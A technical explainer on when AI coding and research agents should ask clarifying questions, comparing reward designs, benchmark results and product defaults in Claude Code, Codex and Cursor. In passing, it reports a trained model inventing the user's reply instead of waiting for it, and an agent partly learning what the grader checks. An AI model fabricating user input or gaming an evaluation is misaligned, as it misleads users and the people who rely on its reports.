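3. **Choose what to change.** If one error is rare and the other common, adjust willingness, for example by telling the agent truthfully how available the user is. If both are common, try to improve discrimination. One untested instruction, adapted from CONTRA, would be: "Before asking, check that the request and files do not contain the answer. Name two plausible answers and what you would do differently under each. If nothing would differ, do not ask."
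4. **Change one instruction at a time** and rerun the same tasks. Calculate both error rates, d′ and the cost per task at the product's own share of incomplete requests. A change that only moves willingness is still worth keeping if it lowers that cost.
5. **Test the final version once on the tasks set aside**, alongside the original. Some of the improvement will usually disappear. With 100 incomplete tasks and a missed-ask rate of 20 percent, chance alone can make the best of ten equally good wordings look as much as 6 points better than it is.
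6. **Repeat the test after every change of model or harness**, since, as Trinh and colleagues point out, the ability to ask selectively belongs to the whole system. ClarifyGPT's gap recall was 37 percent with GPT-5-mini and 18 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Include a run without the added instruction, because a new model may ask well enough without it.

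## Training agents to ask at the right times

Training changes the model itself rather than the instructions it reads. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the behavior in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Even if the reward doesn't depend directly on questions, it affects how often the agent asks them, because asking can lead to a higher or lower score than guessing.

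### What different rewards teach

Suppose an attempt at the order server task earns 1 point if the fix is what the user wanted. With the incomplete request, an agent that guesses is right 70 percent of the time, and an agent that asks is always right. With the complete request, both are always right. Each cell below shows the average reward for asking, then for not asking.

| Reward | Complete request | Incomplete request | What the agent learns |
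|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for success | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.7 | To ask on incomplete requests, with no pressure either way on complete ones |
| Success plus 0.2 per question | 1.2 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 0.7 | To ask always |
| Success minus 0.1 per question | 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.7 | To ask only on incomplete requests |
| Success minus 0.4 per question | 0.6 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.7 | Never to ask |

If a developer trains an agent only on tasks with complete instructions and rewards only success, the agent has no reason to ask questions. Asking even lowers the score if nobody replies or if a question uses up one of a limited number of turns.

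The small penalty in the third row works only if the model already asks fairly good questions. If a question gets a useful answer with probability *u*, asking about the incomplete request gains 0.3 × *u* on average and loses 0.1 to the penalty, so asking helps only when *u* is above one third. A model that starts out with worse questions may stop asking before it learns to ask better ones.

A model that hardly ever asks is also difficult to train. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of a small group of attempts at the same task. If the model asks in 1 percent of its attempts, a group of five contains no question 95 percent of the time, so there is no attempt with a question to compare with the others.

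Two experiments from autumn 2026 indicate that rewarding an agent only for results can teach it little about when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for accurate answers to questions about financial tables. After training, it asked for clarification on 8.7 percent of the ambiguous questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on task results, then tested whether it asked about vague instructions and proceeded with complete ones. It chose correctly 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent before training.

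### HiL-Bench's reward for each question

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. They wanted to improve its Ask-F1, but that score arrives only at the end of a run and doesn't show which questions helped. They therefore used a reward with three parts:

- **A hit:** +0.3 for a question that targets a known gap.
- **A miss:** −0.1 for a question that targets no known gap or repeats one already resolved.
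- **Coverage:** at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent found.

The penalty for repeats closes the loophole in Ask-F1, which counts a second question about the same gap as relevant.

If a question has probability *q* of hitting a new gap, its expected reward on the per-question terms alone is

0.3 × *q* − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) = 0.4 × *q* − 0.1.

This is positive when *q* is above 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. With a reward of *a* for a hit and a penalty of *b* for a miss, the break-even is *b* / (*a* + *b*):

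| Reward for a hit | Penalty for a miss | Chance of a hit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | Any chance above 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |

A developer can base these values on the user's time. In the order server example, a miss wastes 5 minutes, and a hit saves 60 minutes minus the 5 it takes to answer. If a gap left open always leads to a wrong guess, the reward for a hit should be 11 times the penalty for a miss (55/5), so asking breaks even when the chance of a hit is about 8 percent. HiL-Bench's ratio of 3 to 1 is right when closing a gap saves the user the time it takes to answer four questions.

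The coverage reward makes asking more attractive. On a task with four gaps, each new gap found adds 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 and the break-even hit rate falls to 0.1/0.65, or about 15 percent. The total reward still discourages indiscriminate questions. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps. It would score 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, while an agent that asked nothing would score 0.

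Elfeki and colleagues also set the final reward to zero when the agent finds no gaps, which they say keeps it from learning to avoid questions. But coverage is already zero in that case, so the rule changes nothing. The incentive to ask comes from the rewards for finding gaps.

None of the three parts rewards solving the task. Even so, the trained model solved more tasks as well as asking better questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained separate versions for coding and databases, each on 120 tasks, and tested them on 30 others from each domain. They report that precision, recall and pass@3 all rose, but they show the sizes of the gains only in a chart. An online summary of the paper by Elfeki and colleagues gives these figures for the version trained on databases:

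| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database tasks | 18% | 46% |
| Pass@3, database tasks | 4% | 21% |

Solving 4 percent of 30 tasks means solving about one, and solving 21 percent means solving about six. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 1 to 17 percent and 10 to 37 percent, so it is very uncertain how much the share of solved tasks improved. The rise in Ask-F1 is more certain because the 30 database tasks contain about 120 gaps.

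According to the same summary, the version trained only on databases gained 13 points in Ask-F1 on coding tasks. Training on coding tasks also improved Ask-F1 on databases. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty in general rather than habits specific to one domain. They may be right, but a model that learned only to expect several gaps and ask narrow questions would also improve in both domains, because every task has three to five gaps and the same simulated user rejects questions that are too broad.

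### CIGAsk: crediting a question by its answer

CIGAsk, the training method that Li, Wu and Meng published in September 2026, needs only the correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous, whereas HiL-Bench's reward needs a list of gaps for every task. CIGAsk combines a reward for the accuracy of the final answer with separate rewards for how and when the model asks.

The reward for how to ask is called counterfactual information gain. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The gain is

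log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it).

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means, and the user replies "as of December 31, 2019". If the reply raised the probability of the correct figure from 30 to 90 percent, the gain would be log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question would be 0.33. An untrained model asks for "more context", and the user just restates the question, so the reward would be close to zero.

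Without the frozen copy, the scorer would change along with the model it scores. When Li, Wu and Meng used the current model to calculate the gain, the trained model asked questions about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with 87 percent with the frozen copy.

This gain can't teach the model anything about attempts in which it asked nothing. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus for when to ask:

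| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| **Model asks** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Model stays silent** | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model assigns probability *p* to a request being ambiguous, asking earns an average reward of 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*), and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Asking is better when *p* is above one third. Raising all the 0.3 values by the same factor does not change this threshold. It only gives the decision more weight against the other rewards. To make the model ask less readily, a developer would have to raise the penalty for asking on clear requests relative to the other values.

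Li, Wu and Meng first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, but the model asked none until it was also trained with reinforcement learning. They tested versions with and without the two added rewards on 1,952 requests from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and d′ measures discrimination, as in the previous section.

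| Rewards used | Missed-ask rate | False-ask rate | d′ | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 91.3% | 3.5% | 0.5 | 68.3 |
| Accuracy and information gain | 82.9% | 3.6% | 0.8 | 73.6 |
| Accuracy and bonus | 23.7% | 16.7% | 1.7 | 74.4 |
| All three | 12.7% | 26.0% | 1.8 | 79.5 |

The bonus accounts for most of the improvement in discrimination. Adding information gain to it mainly made the model more likely to ask, but also improved its answers, including on requests where it had asked. The effect on question quality was much larger with a 3-billion-parameter model. Without information gain, that model asked about as often, but its answers after asking were almost all wrong.

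Without the bonus, malformed questions were also about twice as common. Often the model wrote a question and then invented the user's reply instead of letting the simulated user answer.

A false-ask rate of 26 percent is high when only 16 percent of requests are ambiguous, because about 39 percent of the model's questions would be necessary. The same training worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, which had a false-ask rate of 3.1 percent and a missed-ask rate of 18.7 percent. About 83 percent of its questions were justified. The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ so much, and developers can't assume that a reward tuned on one model will give similar error rates on another.

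Each of these results comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be chance. With information gain included, the answer score was 73.6 with no bonus, 70.2 with a bonus of 0.1, 79.5 with 0.3 and 70.3 with 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus should be worse than none and a medium one much better. If these differences are mostly random, the gap of about five points between the full method and the versions with one reward removed could be random too. The fall in the missed-ask rate from 83 to 13 percent is too large to dismiss as chance.

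After training, the model asked for clarification on only 5.6 and 9.4 percent of requests in two sets of trivia and search questions that it had not trained on. Some of its clarifying questions were sensible. For example, it asked for the year when a user wanted to know who had won an Oscar "this month".

### CLEAT: comparing a question with carrying on

A reply can make the correct answer more likely without improving what the agent does, because the agent might have succeeded anyway or might fail to use the reply. CLEAT (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures the reply's effect on the agent directly by running the rest of the task with and without it.

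From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, the training program makes the agent ask about a particular detail in some runs and lets it carry on as it likes in others. The difference in average reward is the value of asking about that detail. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help with the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline does. The training might produce these invented scores:

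| What the agent does | Scores | Average | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Asks about an arrival deadline | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Asks about the airline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent may still ask its own questions as it continues, so the comparison measures what the extra question adds to the agent's normal behavior. The result is the value of information for this agent, given the mistakes it makes.

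The same runs train both the agent and a small separate model, the controller. The agent learns from each run's score minus the average score for carrying on without asking. The controller learns to predict the value of each possible question. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. It doesn't need to run the task both ways again.

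With only five runs at each point, individual estimates are noisy. If each run is equally likely to succeed or fail, the difference between two averages of two runs has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as for a single run. The method relies on the controller to average over many conversations.

The value of a question also changes during training, rising as the agent gets better at using answers and falling as it gets better at working without them. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

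IN3, a mix of vague and complete instructions, gives the clearest measure of when the agent asks. An agent judges an instruction correctly if it asks about a vague one or proceeds with a complete one. The last column shows the share of missing details the agent obtained, weighted by importance.

| Model | Correct judgments | Missing details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 65.7% | 54.3% |
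| Qwen3 4B, rewarded for task results | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate examples | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 4B with CLEAT | 83.95% | 67.6% |

CLEAT also did better than an untrained model with 14 billion parameters, which judged 70.1 percent of the instructions correctly.

With CLEAT, the agent asked on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions, so its missed-ask rate was 14.4 percent. The paper doesn't give a false-ask rate, but it must be above 16 percent, because the agent was right on 83.95 percent of all instructions and did better than that on the vague ones. The false-ask rate would be about 18 percent if half the instructions were vague and 31 percent if nine tenths were.

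One reason for this may be that questions usually carried no penalty. The reward formula includes a penalty per question, but it is zero unless the benchmark specifies one, so the controller asks whenever the expected benefit is above zero. A developer who wants fewer interruptions could subtract a penalty for each question during training, using the values from the earlier sections.

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the paper's tests. In travel planning, it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the next best method. In telecoms customer service, it led by less than one point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. Training also improved the agent itself. Much of the gain remained when the researchers removed the controller after training and let the agent choose its own questions, with the travel score falling only to 59.5 percent.

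Training can also remove the need for a question. When a user asked for a script to "calculate the average" of a CSV file without naming the column, the untrained model wrote a script that always used the first column, while the trained model wrote one that let the user choose. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows a good outcome that a test would count as a failure to ask.

The method requires the training program to continue a conversation several times from the same point, which is easy with a simulated user but hardly possible with a real one.

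### Rewarding questions without running the task

Running a coding agent to the end for every question is expensive. *Asking What Matters* avoids this by training a separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, that only writes questions. It asks them all at once, and another agent then uses the answers to fix the software issue. A language model acts as judge and scores each set of questions in four stages:

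1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue does not already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that do not resemble other questions in the set or stock questions used for other issues.
3. **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the full version of the issue.
4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the questions, based on how much each type of information helped in the earlier experiments. A question about error information counts for 0.34 and one about expected behavior for 0.105.

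The final reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that fails a stage earns nothing and goes no further. The order of the stages prevents some easy tricks. For example, if an issue says that a build fails with exit code 1, asking for the exit code would fail the first stage, even though it would pass the answerability stage because the full issue contains the answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained the model on 3,000 examples to imitate and then on 1,000 issues with this reward. On 250 incomplete issues, the results were:

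| Questions written by | Questions per issue | Answerable | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | | 22.4% |
| Model trained only on examples | 1.5 | 38% | 24.2% |
| Model trained without the answerability stage | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| Model trained without the relevance stage | 2.2 | 39% | 32.0% |
| Model trained with all four stages | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |

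The fully trained CLARITI model solved about as many issues as GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. It solved three more, too small a difference to count as a lead. About the same share of each model's questions was answerable, so CLARITI got roughly 1.1 answers per issue and GPT-5 roughly 1.9. The information CLARITI asked for was apparently more useful. It asked for error information in 26 percent of its questions, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.

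The ablations are harder to interpret. The paper concludes from the third row of the table that unanswerable questions harm the agent, but the agent in that row still solved slightly more issues than one that asked no questions. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely, yet they raised success to 29.6 percent.

The relevance weights may also suit only some agents, because they come from the experiments with Seed OSS 36B. A stronger agent may not need to be told the error. A team using this approach should recalculate the weights for its own agent.

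Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, went further and left both task success and the list of missing information out of the reward. Their model earned up to 1 point for using the required format, which included a clarifying question, and more if a language model judged the question to be relevant, clear and specific. Success on simulated booking tasks rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, and conversations shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. But the model earns points for asking a question in every case, and Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward has no penalty for unnecessary ones.

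A simpler method did almost as well, at 45.7 percent. It used pairs of conversations for training, in which one agent asked a question and succeeded while the other skipped the question and failed. In this experiment, the examples may have mattered more than the details of the reward.

### Complete tasks in the training mix

Most of these models never had a chance to learn when to stay silent:

| Model | Complete tasks in training | False-ask rate after training |
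|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench's 32-billion-parameter model | None | Not measured |
| CIGAsk | 84% of PACIFIC | 26.0% with Qwen, 3.1% with Gemma |
| CLEAT | Share not stated | Above 16% on IN3, by calculation |
| CLARITI | None | Not measured |
| SpeakRL | None | Not measured |

A model trained only on incomplete tasks may have learned to treat every request as incomplete. Testing it on complete tasks as controls would reveal this, but correcting it would probably require adding complete tasks to the training.

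The proportion of complete tasks also affects what the model learns. CIGAsk's bonus gives these average rewards to two simple strategies:

| Share of ambiguous requests | Always ask | Never ask |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (PACIFIC) | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 79% (AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions) | +0.17 | −0.24 |

A model that can't tell complete requests from incomplete ones does better on PACIFIC by never asking and on AmbigNQ by always asking. A developer should therefore either match the training mix to the product's own requests or adjust the rewards to compensate for any mismatch. Li, Wu and Meng trained on both datasets but report the two error rates only for PACIFIC.

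HiL-Bench's reward would need only a small change to include complete tasks. Each question on such a task would already lose 0.1, and the developer would have to define coverage as zero when there are no gaps. But this would only weakly discourage unnecessary questions. On a task with four gaps, an agent that finds them all with four questions earns 2.2, while four questions on a complete task lose only 0.4. If 16 percent of the training tasks had four gaps and the rest were complete, an agent that always asked four questions, and found a gap with each one when there were gaps, would still earn more than an agent that never asked. It would earn even more by asking only when something was missing, but it would learn this faster with a larger penalty on complete tasks.

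### Whether the gains survive a different user

A model trained to ask questions can also adapt to the habits of the simulated user that answers them. HiL-Bench's model, CLEAT and SpeakRL were each tested with the same simulated user they were trained with, so their results can't show whether the skill carries over to another user.

CLARITI provides better evidence. During training, Qwen3 32B judged its questions, and no simulated user answered them. In the test, GPT-5 judged the questions and played the user, and the issues came from different software projects. The gains persisted despite these changes, at least with a simulated user who answered from the full issue.

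Li, Wu and Meng retrained their 7-billion-parameter model with two other simulated users in place of GPT-4o, though they don't specify whether the user in the test changed as well:

| Simulated user | Missed-ask rate | False-ask rate | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 26.0% | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 22.0% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.8% | 13.0% | 67.7 |

The smallest simulated user often gave the wrong answer. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, its replies matched the intended meaning only once, while the 7-billion-parameter user's replies matched every time. When the model asked which period the user meant, the smallest user said "Fiscal Year 2019", but the right answer was the first to second quarter. Even a good question yields little or no information gain if the reply is wrong, so the model learned to ask less.

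Real users fall somewhere between these extremes. They usually know what they want, but they may reply vaguely, late or not at all. A model trained with a user who always gives correct, specific replies will probably overestimate how useful questions are and ask real users too often, unless its training also includes less useful replies.

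## How coding and research products decide when to ask

Users can't retrain a product's model, but they can often choose a mode, add standing instructions or change what happens when a question goes unanswered. The makers' documentation describes how questions are supposed to work but gives no error rates, so evidence about actual behavior has to come from usage data and outside tests. The products change every few weeks, so each description below applies only to the date given.

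### Questions in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, as of November 2026, Claude calls the tool when a task has several valid approaches. Each call contains one to four multiple-choice questions, with two to four options each. For the order server, the options might be to return an error message or an empty receipt. Developers who build their own applications on the same software can add an "Other" box so that users can give an answer Claude did not list.

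Questions are especially common in plan mode, in which Claude explores the code and asks about requirements before it proposes a plan. Other setups can prevent questions altogether. Subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a task, can't use the question tool. Neither can an agent whose developer limited it to a list of tools that omits this one. Either restriction can cause a high missed-ask rate, so it helps to rule out both before attributing the rate to the model.

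Claude Code uses the same function to send the application both questions and permission requests, so anyone reading a log has to separate them by tool name. The number of permission requests can change independently of the number of questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from about August 2026, describes an automatic check for dangerous actions that replaces most permission prompts on several plans.

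OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar tool called request_user_input. Its first version, which Rao described in *Feat: request user input tool* in early 2026, allowed one to three questions and advised the model to ask only one unless several independent decisions were blocking progress. According to a change note in *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's code, the tool was at first limited to Plan mode. Version 0.106, released on February 26, 2026, also made it available in the default mode.

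As of August 2026, the agent in Cursor's *Plan Mode* asks questions, researches the code and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan before telling the agent to start the work. Cursor suggests this mode when a message contains words that indicate a complex task, and advises users to skip it for quick or familiar changes. But a request that looks quick, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", can still be incomplete.

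Outside Plan mode, Cursor largely lets the model decide whether to ask. In mid-2026, ForumDragon complained in the company forum post *Wish Cursor would ask more questions back* that adding rules had not helped. A reply explained that whether the agent asks or assumes is mostly model behavior, which the product does not enforce. It recommended Plan mode or a rule to ask whenever the agent can't verify something from the code.

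### When nobody answers

When a user doesn't answer a question, an agent can either wait, possibly all night, or continue and risk making a decision the user wanted to make. For a time in mid-2026, Claude Code continued if the user did not respond. Thariq, the engineer who built the tool, explained on Hacker News that questions had begun to block long jobs unexpectedly. One user there described leaving Claude to work for hours and returning to find it had asked a question near the start. But some users had come to rely on questions as a safety check, which Thariq had not intended. The change was also missing from the release notes.

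Anthropic reversed the earlier default in early July 2026, so Claude Code now waits for an answer unless the user sets a time limit. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that users can set this limit in their own settings but not in a shared project's settings. When the limit expires, Claude continues with whichever option is selected on the screen.

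| Product | Without an answer | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, July 2026 | Waits | Can set a time limit |
| Codex, July 2026 | May continue after 60 seconds | Can block the timer with a small added program |
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Continues on its best judgment after 15 minutes | Limit can range from 30 seconds to an hour |

The Codex row comes from Aident's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a software vendor's guide to stopping the timer. A commenter replying to Thariq wrote that OpenAI had declined to add a setting that turns the timer off. The last row comes from the documentation of OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in AM-Bench.

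Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour job at 10 p.m. and after an hour reaches a choice that depends on the user, who will be back at 8 a.m.

| What the agent does | Finished if its guess is right | Finished if its guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for an answer | 3 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
| Carries on with its guess | 6 a.m. | 3 p.m. |
| Asks before the user leaves (5 minutes) | 6:05 a.m. | 6:05 a.m. |

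When an agent has a question and the user is away, it can wait for an answer or guess and keep working. An agent that guesses never finishes later than one that waits, provided the user spots a wrong guess at once and the agent can undo the work. Waiting is safer if acting on the guess might delete a branch or send an email, or if the user might accept the result without checking it. A single time limit for all questions can't distinguish between these cases. If the agent can foresee the choice, it is best to ask before the user leaves.

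A short time limit can also run out while the user is still thinking, as if they were away. *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a request on Cursor's forum, describes as many as ten questions at once, some of which required investigation. When the time ran out, the half-finished answers disappeared, and the model received a message that the user had chosen to skip the questions. This was misleading because choosing to skip a question suggests that the user has no preference, whereas silence may mean only that the user has not seen it. OpenClaw's tool returns "no_answer" instead.

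Cursor confirmed one cause of such messages in a reply to *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. If the connection drops while a question is open, the software loses track of the question. In another thread, *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, Jeremy_Taylor (2026) reported questions that never appeared on the screen, and the company replied that it had since shipped several fixes. These bug reports show how an agent can ask a good question and still end up guessing, but they don't indicate how common the problem is.

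Codex's developers have been working on a way for the agent to ask questions without having to either wait for the answers or guess them. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), an independent blog post, describes a test version from early September in which questions wait in a queue while the agent continues to work. The user sees how many are pending and can answer, postpone or skip each one. New questions have a countdown, but it stops when the user opens the question or starts typing, so they have time to think.

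Asking a question and continuing to work before the answer arrives works well if the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer. But if it asks whether a renamed function must keep working under its old name, then edits 20 files assuming the old name can be dropped, a late answer may undo most of that work. A test of such an agent should also record when the answer arrived, because the agent may have done more work between asking the question and learning the answer.

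### What the makers advise

Much of the published advice is about preventing gaps in requests. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends stating the goal, the relevant context, the constraints and what must be true before the task is done. A condition such as "done when empty orders get the same error message as other invalid orders" would have completed the order server request. For users who can't yet describe what they want, the manual suggests using Plan mode or asking Codex to interview them before it writes code.

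OpenAI's instructions to the model are stricter about when to ask. An early-2026 version of the Plan mode prompt, *plan prompt (#9975)*, directs the agent to examine its environment first and to resolve unknowns by finding facts instead of asking. This should keep the agent from asking, for example, which file handles incoming orders. Cursor's page lists the questions before the research, although the forum reply to ForumDragon describes the opposite order. If the page is right, Cursor's agent is more likely to ask for something it was about to find.

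Agents that run unattended need different instructions. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* suggests removing the question tool, or telling the agent to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the decision with a code comment. The comment at least shows reviewers where the agent guessed. Removing the tool doesn't necessarily stop questions, because the model may then ask in an ordinary message and end its turn.

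Anthropic advises other developers to train models to recognize their own uncertainty and raise it with people. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the company writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The article also contains the most extensive published data on when a deployed agent asks.

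### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and had Claude classify them because privacy rules prevented people from reading them. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both happened more on complex tasks, and Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when Claude stops working.

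An agent that asked on every turn would exceed the rate of user interruptions by even more than Claude does, so that comparison doesn't show good judgment. The increase in questions on more complex tasks is more encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that features such as plan mode may affect the result. The data don't label which requests were ambiguous, so they can't be used to calculate how often Claude asked needlessly or failed to ask when it should have.

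The reasons for stopping are more informative:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
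| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that share also held for the most complex tasks, such questions would occur in about 2 percent of those turns (0.13 × 16.4 percent). Many of the stops to offer a choice between approaches probably also concerned gaps in the request, such as an unstated preference. The stops for diagnostic information are the most likely to be unnecessary, because an agent can often run a test itself. Some may be unavoidable, for instance if the fault appears only on the user's phone.

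Some of the interruptions may also mark points where Claude should have asked a question. Almost a third supplied context or corrected Claude, but we can't tell how many of these a question would have prevented. New users interrupted in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. The share of sessions in which users let Claude act without approving each step also rose with experience, from about 20 to over 40 percent. Experienced users seem to give Claude more freedom and step in when they see a problem. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become worse, and a team that tracks them should compare users with similar experience.

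Turn length helps explain why people disagree about time limits. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user is probably still at the keyboard when most questions arrive. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Waiting for an answer works better in short turns than in long ones, where asking questions at the start would be more useful.

### Three places for a question in a research task

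A research agent can take half an hour to search the web and write a long report. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who requests "a report about deep research agents" but cares only about commercial products. The agent might spend that time on the technical design of research prototypes.

Luo and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's and Qwen's research agents ask questions in a built-in step before they search. The product manager would say which agents matter and could then leave. A second design shows the user an editable plan, as Cursor does for code. The plan might include sections on memory, base models and medical uses, which the product manager would delete. A third design lets the agent ask during the search, for example when it discovers that a product has two versions with different features.

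| Design | What it requires for a complete request | Gaps it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the search | Answering or skipping the questions | Those visible in the request |
| Editable plan | Reading and approving the plan | Those that lead to a visible mistake in the plan |
| Questions during the search | Usually nothing | Those that the search uncovers, if the user is still available |

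Questions at the start suit a long unattended run because the user is present and the agent has not yet done work that an answer could make useless. But if the agent asks questions on every request, it also asks on every complete one, so the false-ask rate is 100 percent by design. Suppose 80 of 100 research requests are complete, answering the questions takes 3 minutes, and an off-target report wastes 40 minutes. Users spend 300 minutes answering questions, 240 of them on complete requests. The questions save time overall only if they prevent at least 8 off-target reports among the 20 incomplete requests. A button that skips the questions would cut most of the 240 minutes, but users would have to judge whether their request was complete.

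Asking at the start has another drawback, because the agent knows least then. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 missed most gaps in requests when it couldn't see the data. Coding agents can reduce this problem by reading the project before they ask, which takes a few minutes. A research agent could run a few quick searches first, but many gaps appear only after several steps.

### How well the built-in questions work

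Luo and colleagues compared the question steps of OpenAI's and Qwen's research agents with IntentRL, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained to ask questions before a search. They started with DeepResearch Bench, a set of detailed research requests with scoring criteria. They removed explicit constraints, such as a time period, from each request and gave those constraints to a simulated user, along with preferences inferred from the scoring criteria, such as wanting the report to cover market structure.

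The training set was 50 requests, expanded into 2,347 rounds of question and answer, and the test set was the other 50. The reward was higher when a question resembled a hidden detail that was worth asking about at that point in the conversation. It also included a penalty for repeated or irrelevant questions and a bonus for asking one question at a time, which was halved for two questions and dropped for more. After nine rounds, another model summarized the conversation into a detailed request and passed it to the research agent.

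| Who asked | Questions that matched a hidden detail | Hidden details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's built-in step | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI's built-in step | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| IntentRL, nine rounds | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| IntentRL, three rounds | 43.3% | 14.2% |

One passage of the paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, but its analysis of conversation length uses them as the table does. Nine rounds give IntentRL many chances to find details, but even with three it covered twice as many as OpenAI's step. All the percentages are low, partly because the hidden details include everything the designers drew from the scoring criteria. A real user would probably not care about all of them.

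When IntentRL asks one question per round, about 1.3 of its first three questions match a hidden detail, compared with 3.3 of its first nine, so six more questions uncover about two more details. Reports improved up to nine rounds and got worse with twelve, but the researchers did not account for the extra time users would spend answering. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, so IntentRL can't stop early when a request is complete.

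The more important comparison is between the reports:

| Research agent | Who asked | DeepResearch Bench, overall | PDR-Bench, fit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nobody | 39.4 | 5.73 |
| Qwen | Built-in step | 40.7 | 4.59 |
| Qwen | IntentRL | 43.7 | 6.17 |
| OpenAI | Nobody | 36.6 | 5.29 |
| OpenAI | Built-in step | 40.3 | 5.99 |
| OpenAI | IntentRL | 44.9 | 6.10 |

On DeepResearch Bench, both built-in steps helped, and IntentRL helped more. But this test favors IntentRL because the simulated user's preferences come from the criteria that determine the score. An agent that learns to ask about these preferences is partly learning what the grader will check. PDR-Bench is a fairer test because it pairs unaltered requests with profiles of real users. On 50 tasks there, IntentRL's lead over OpenAI's own questions shrinks to 0.11, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

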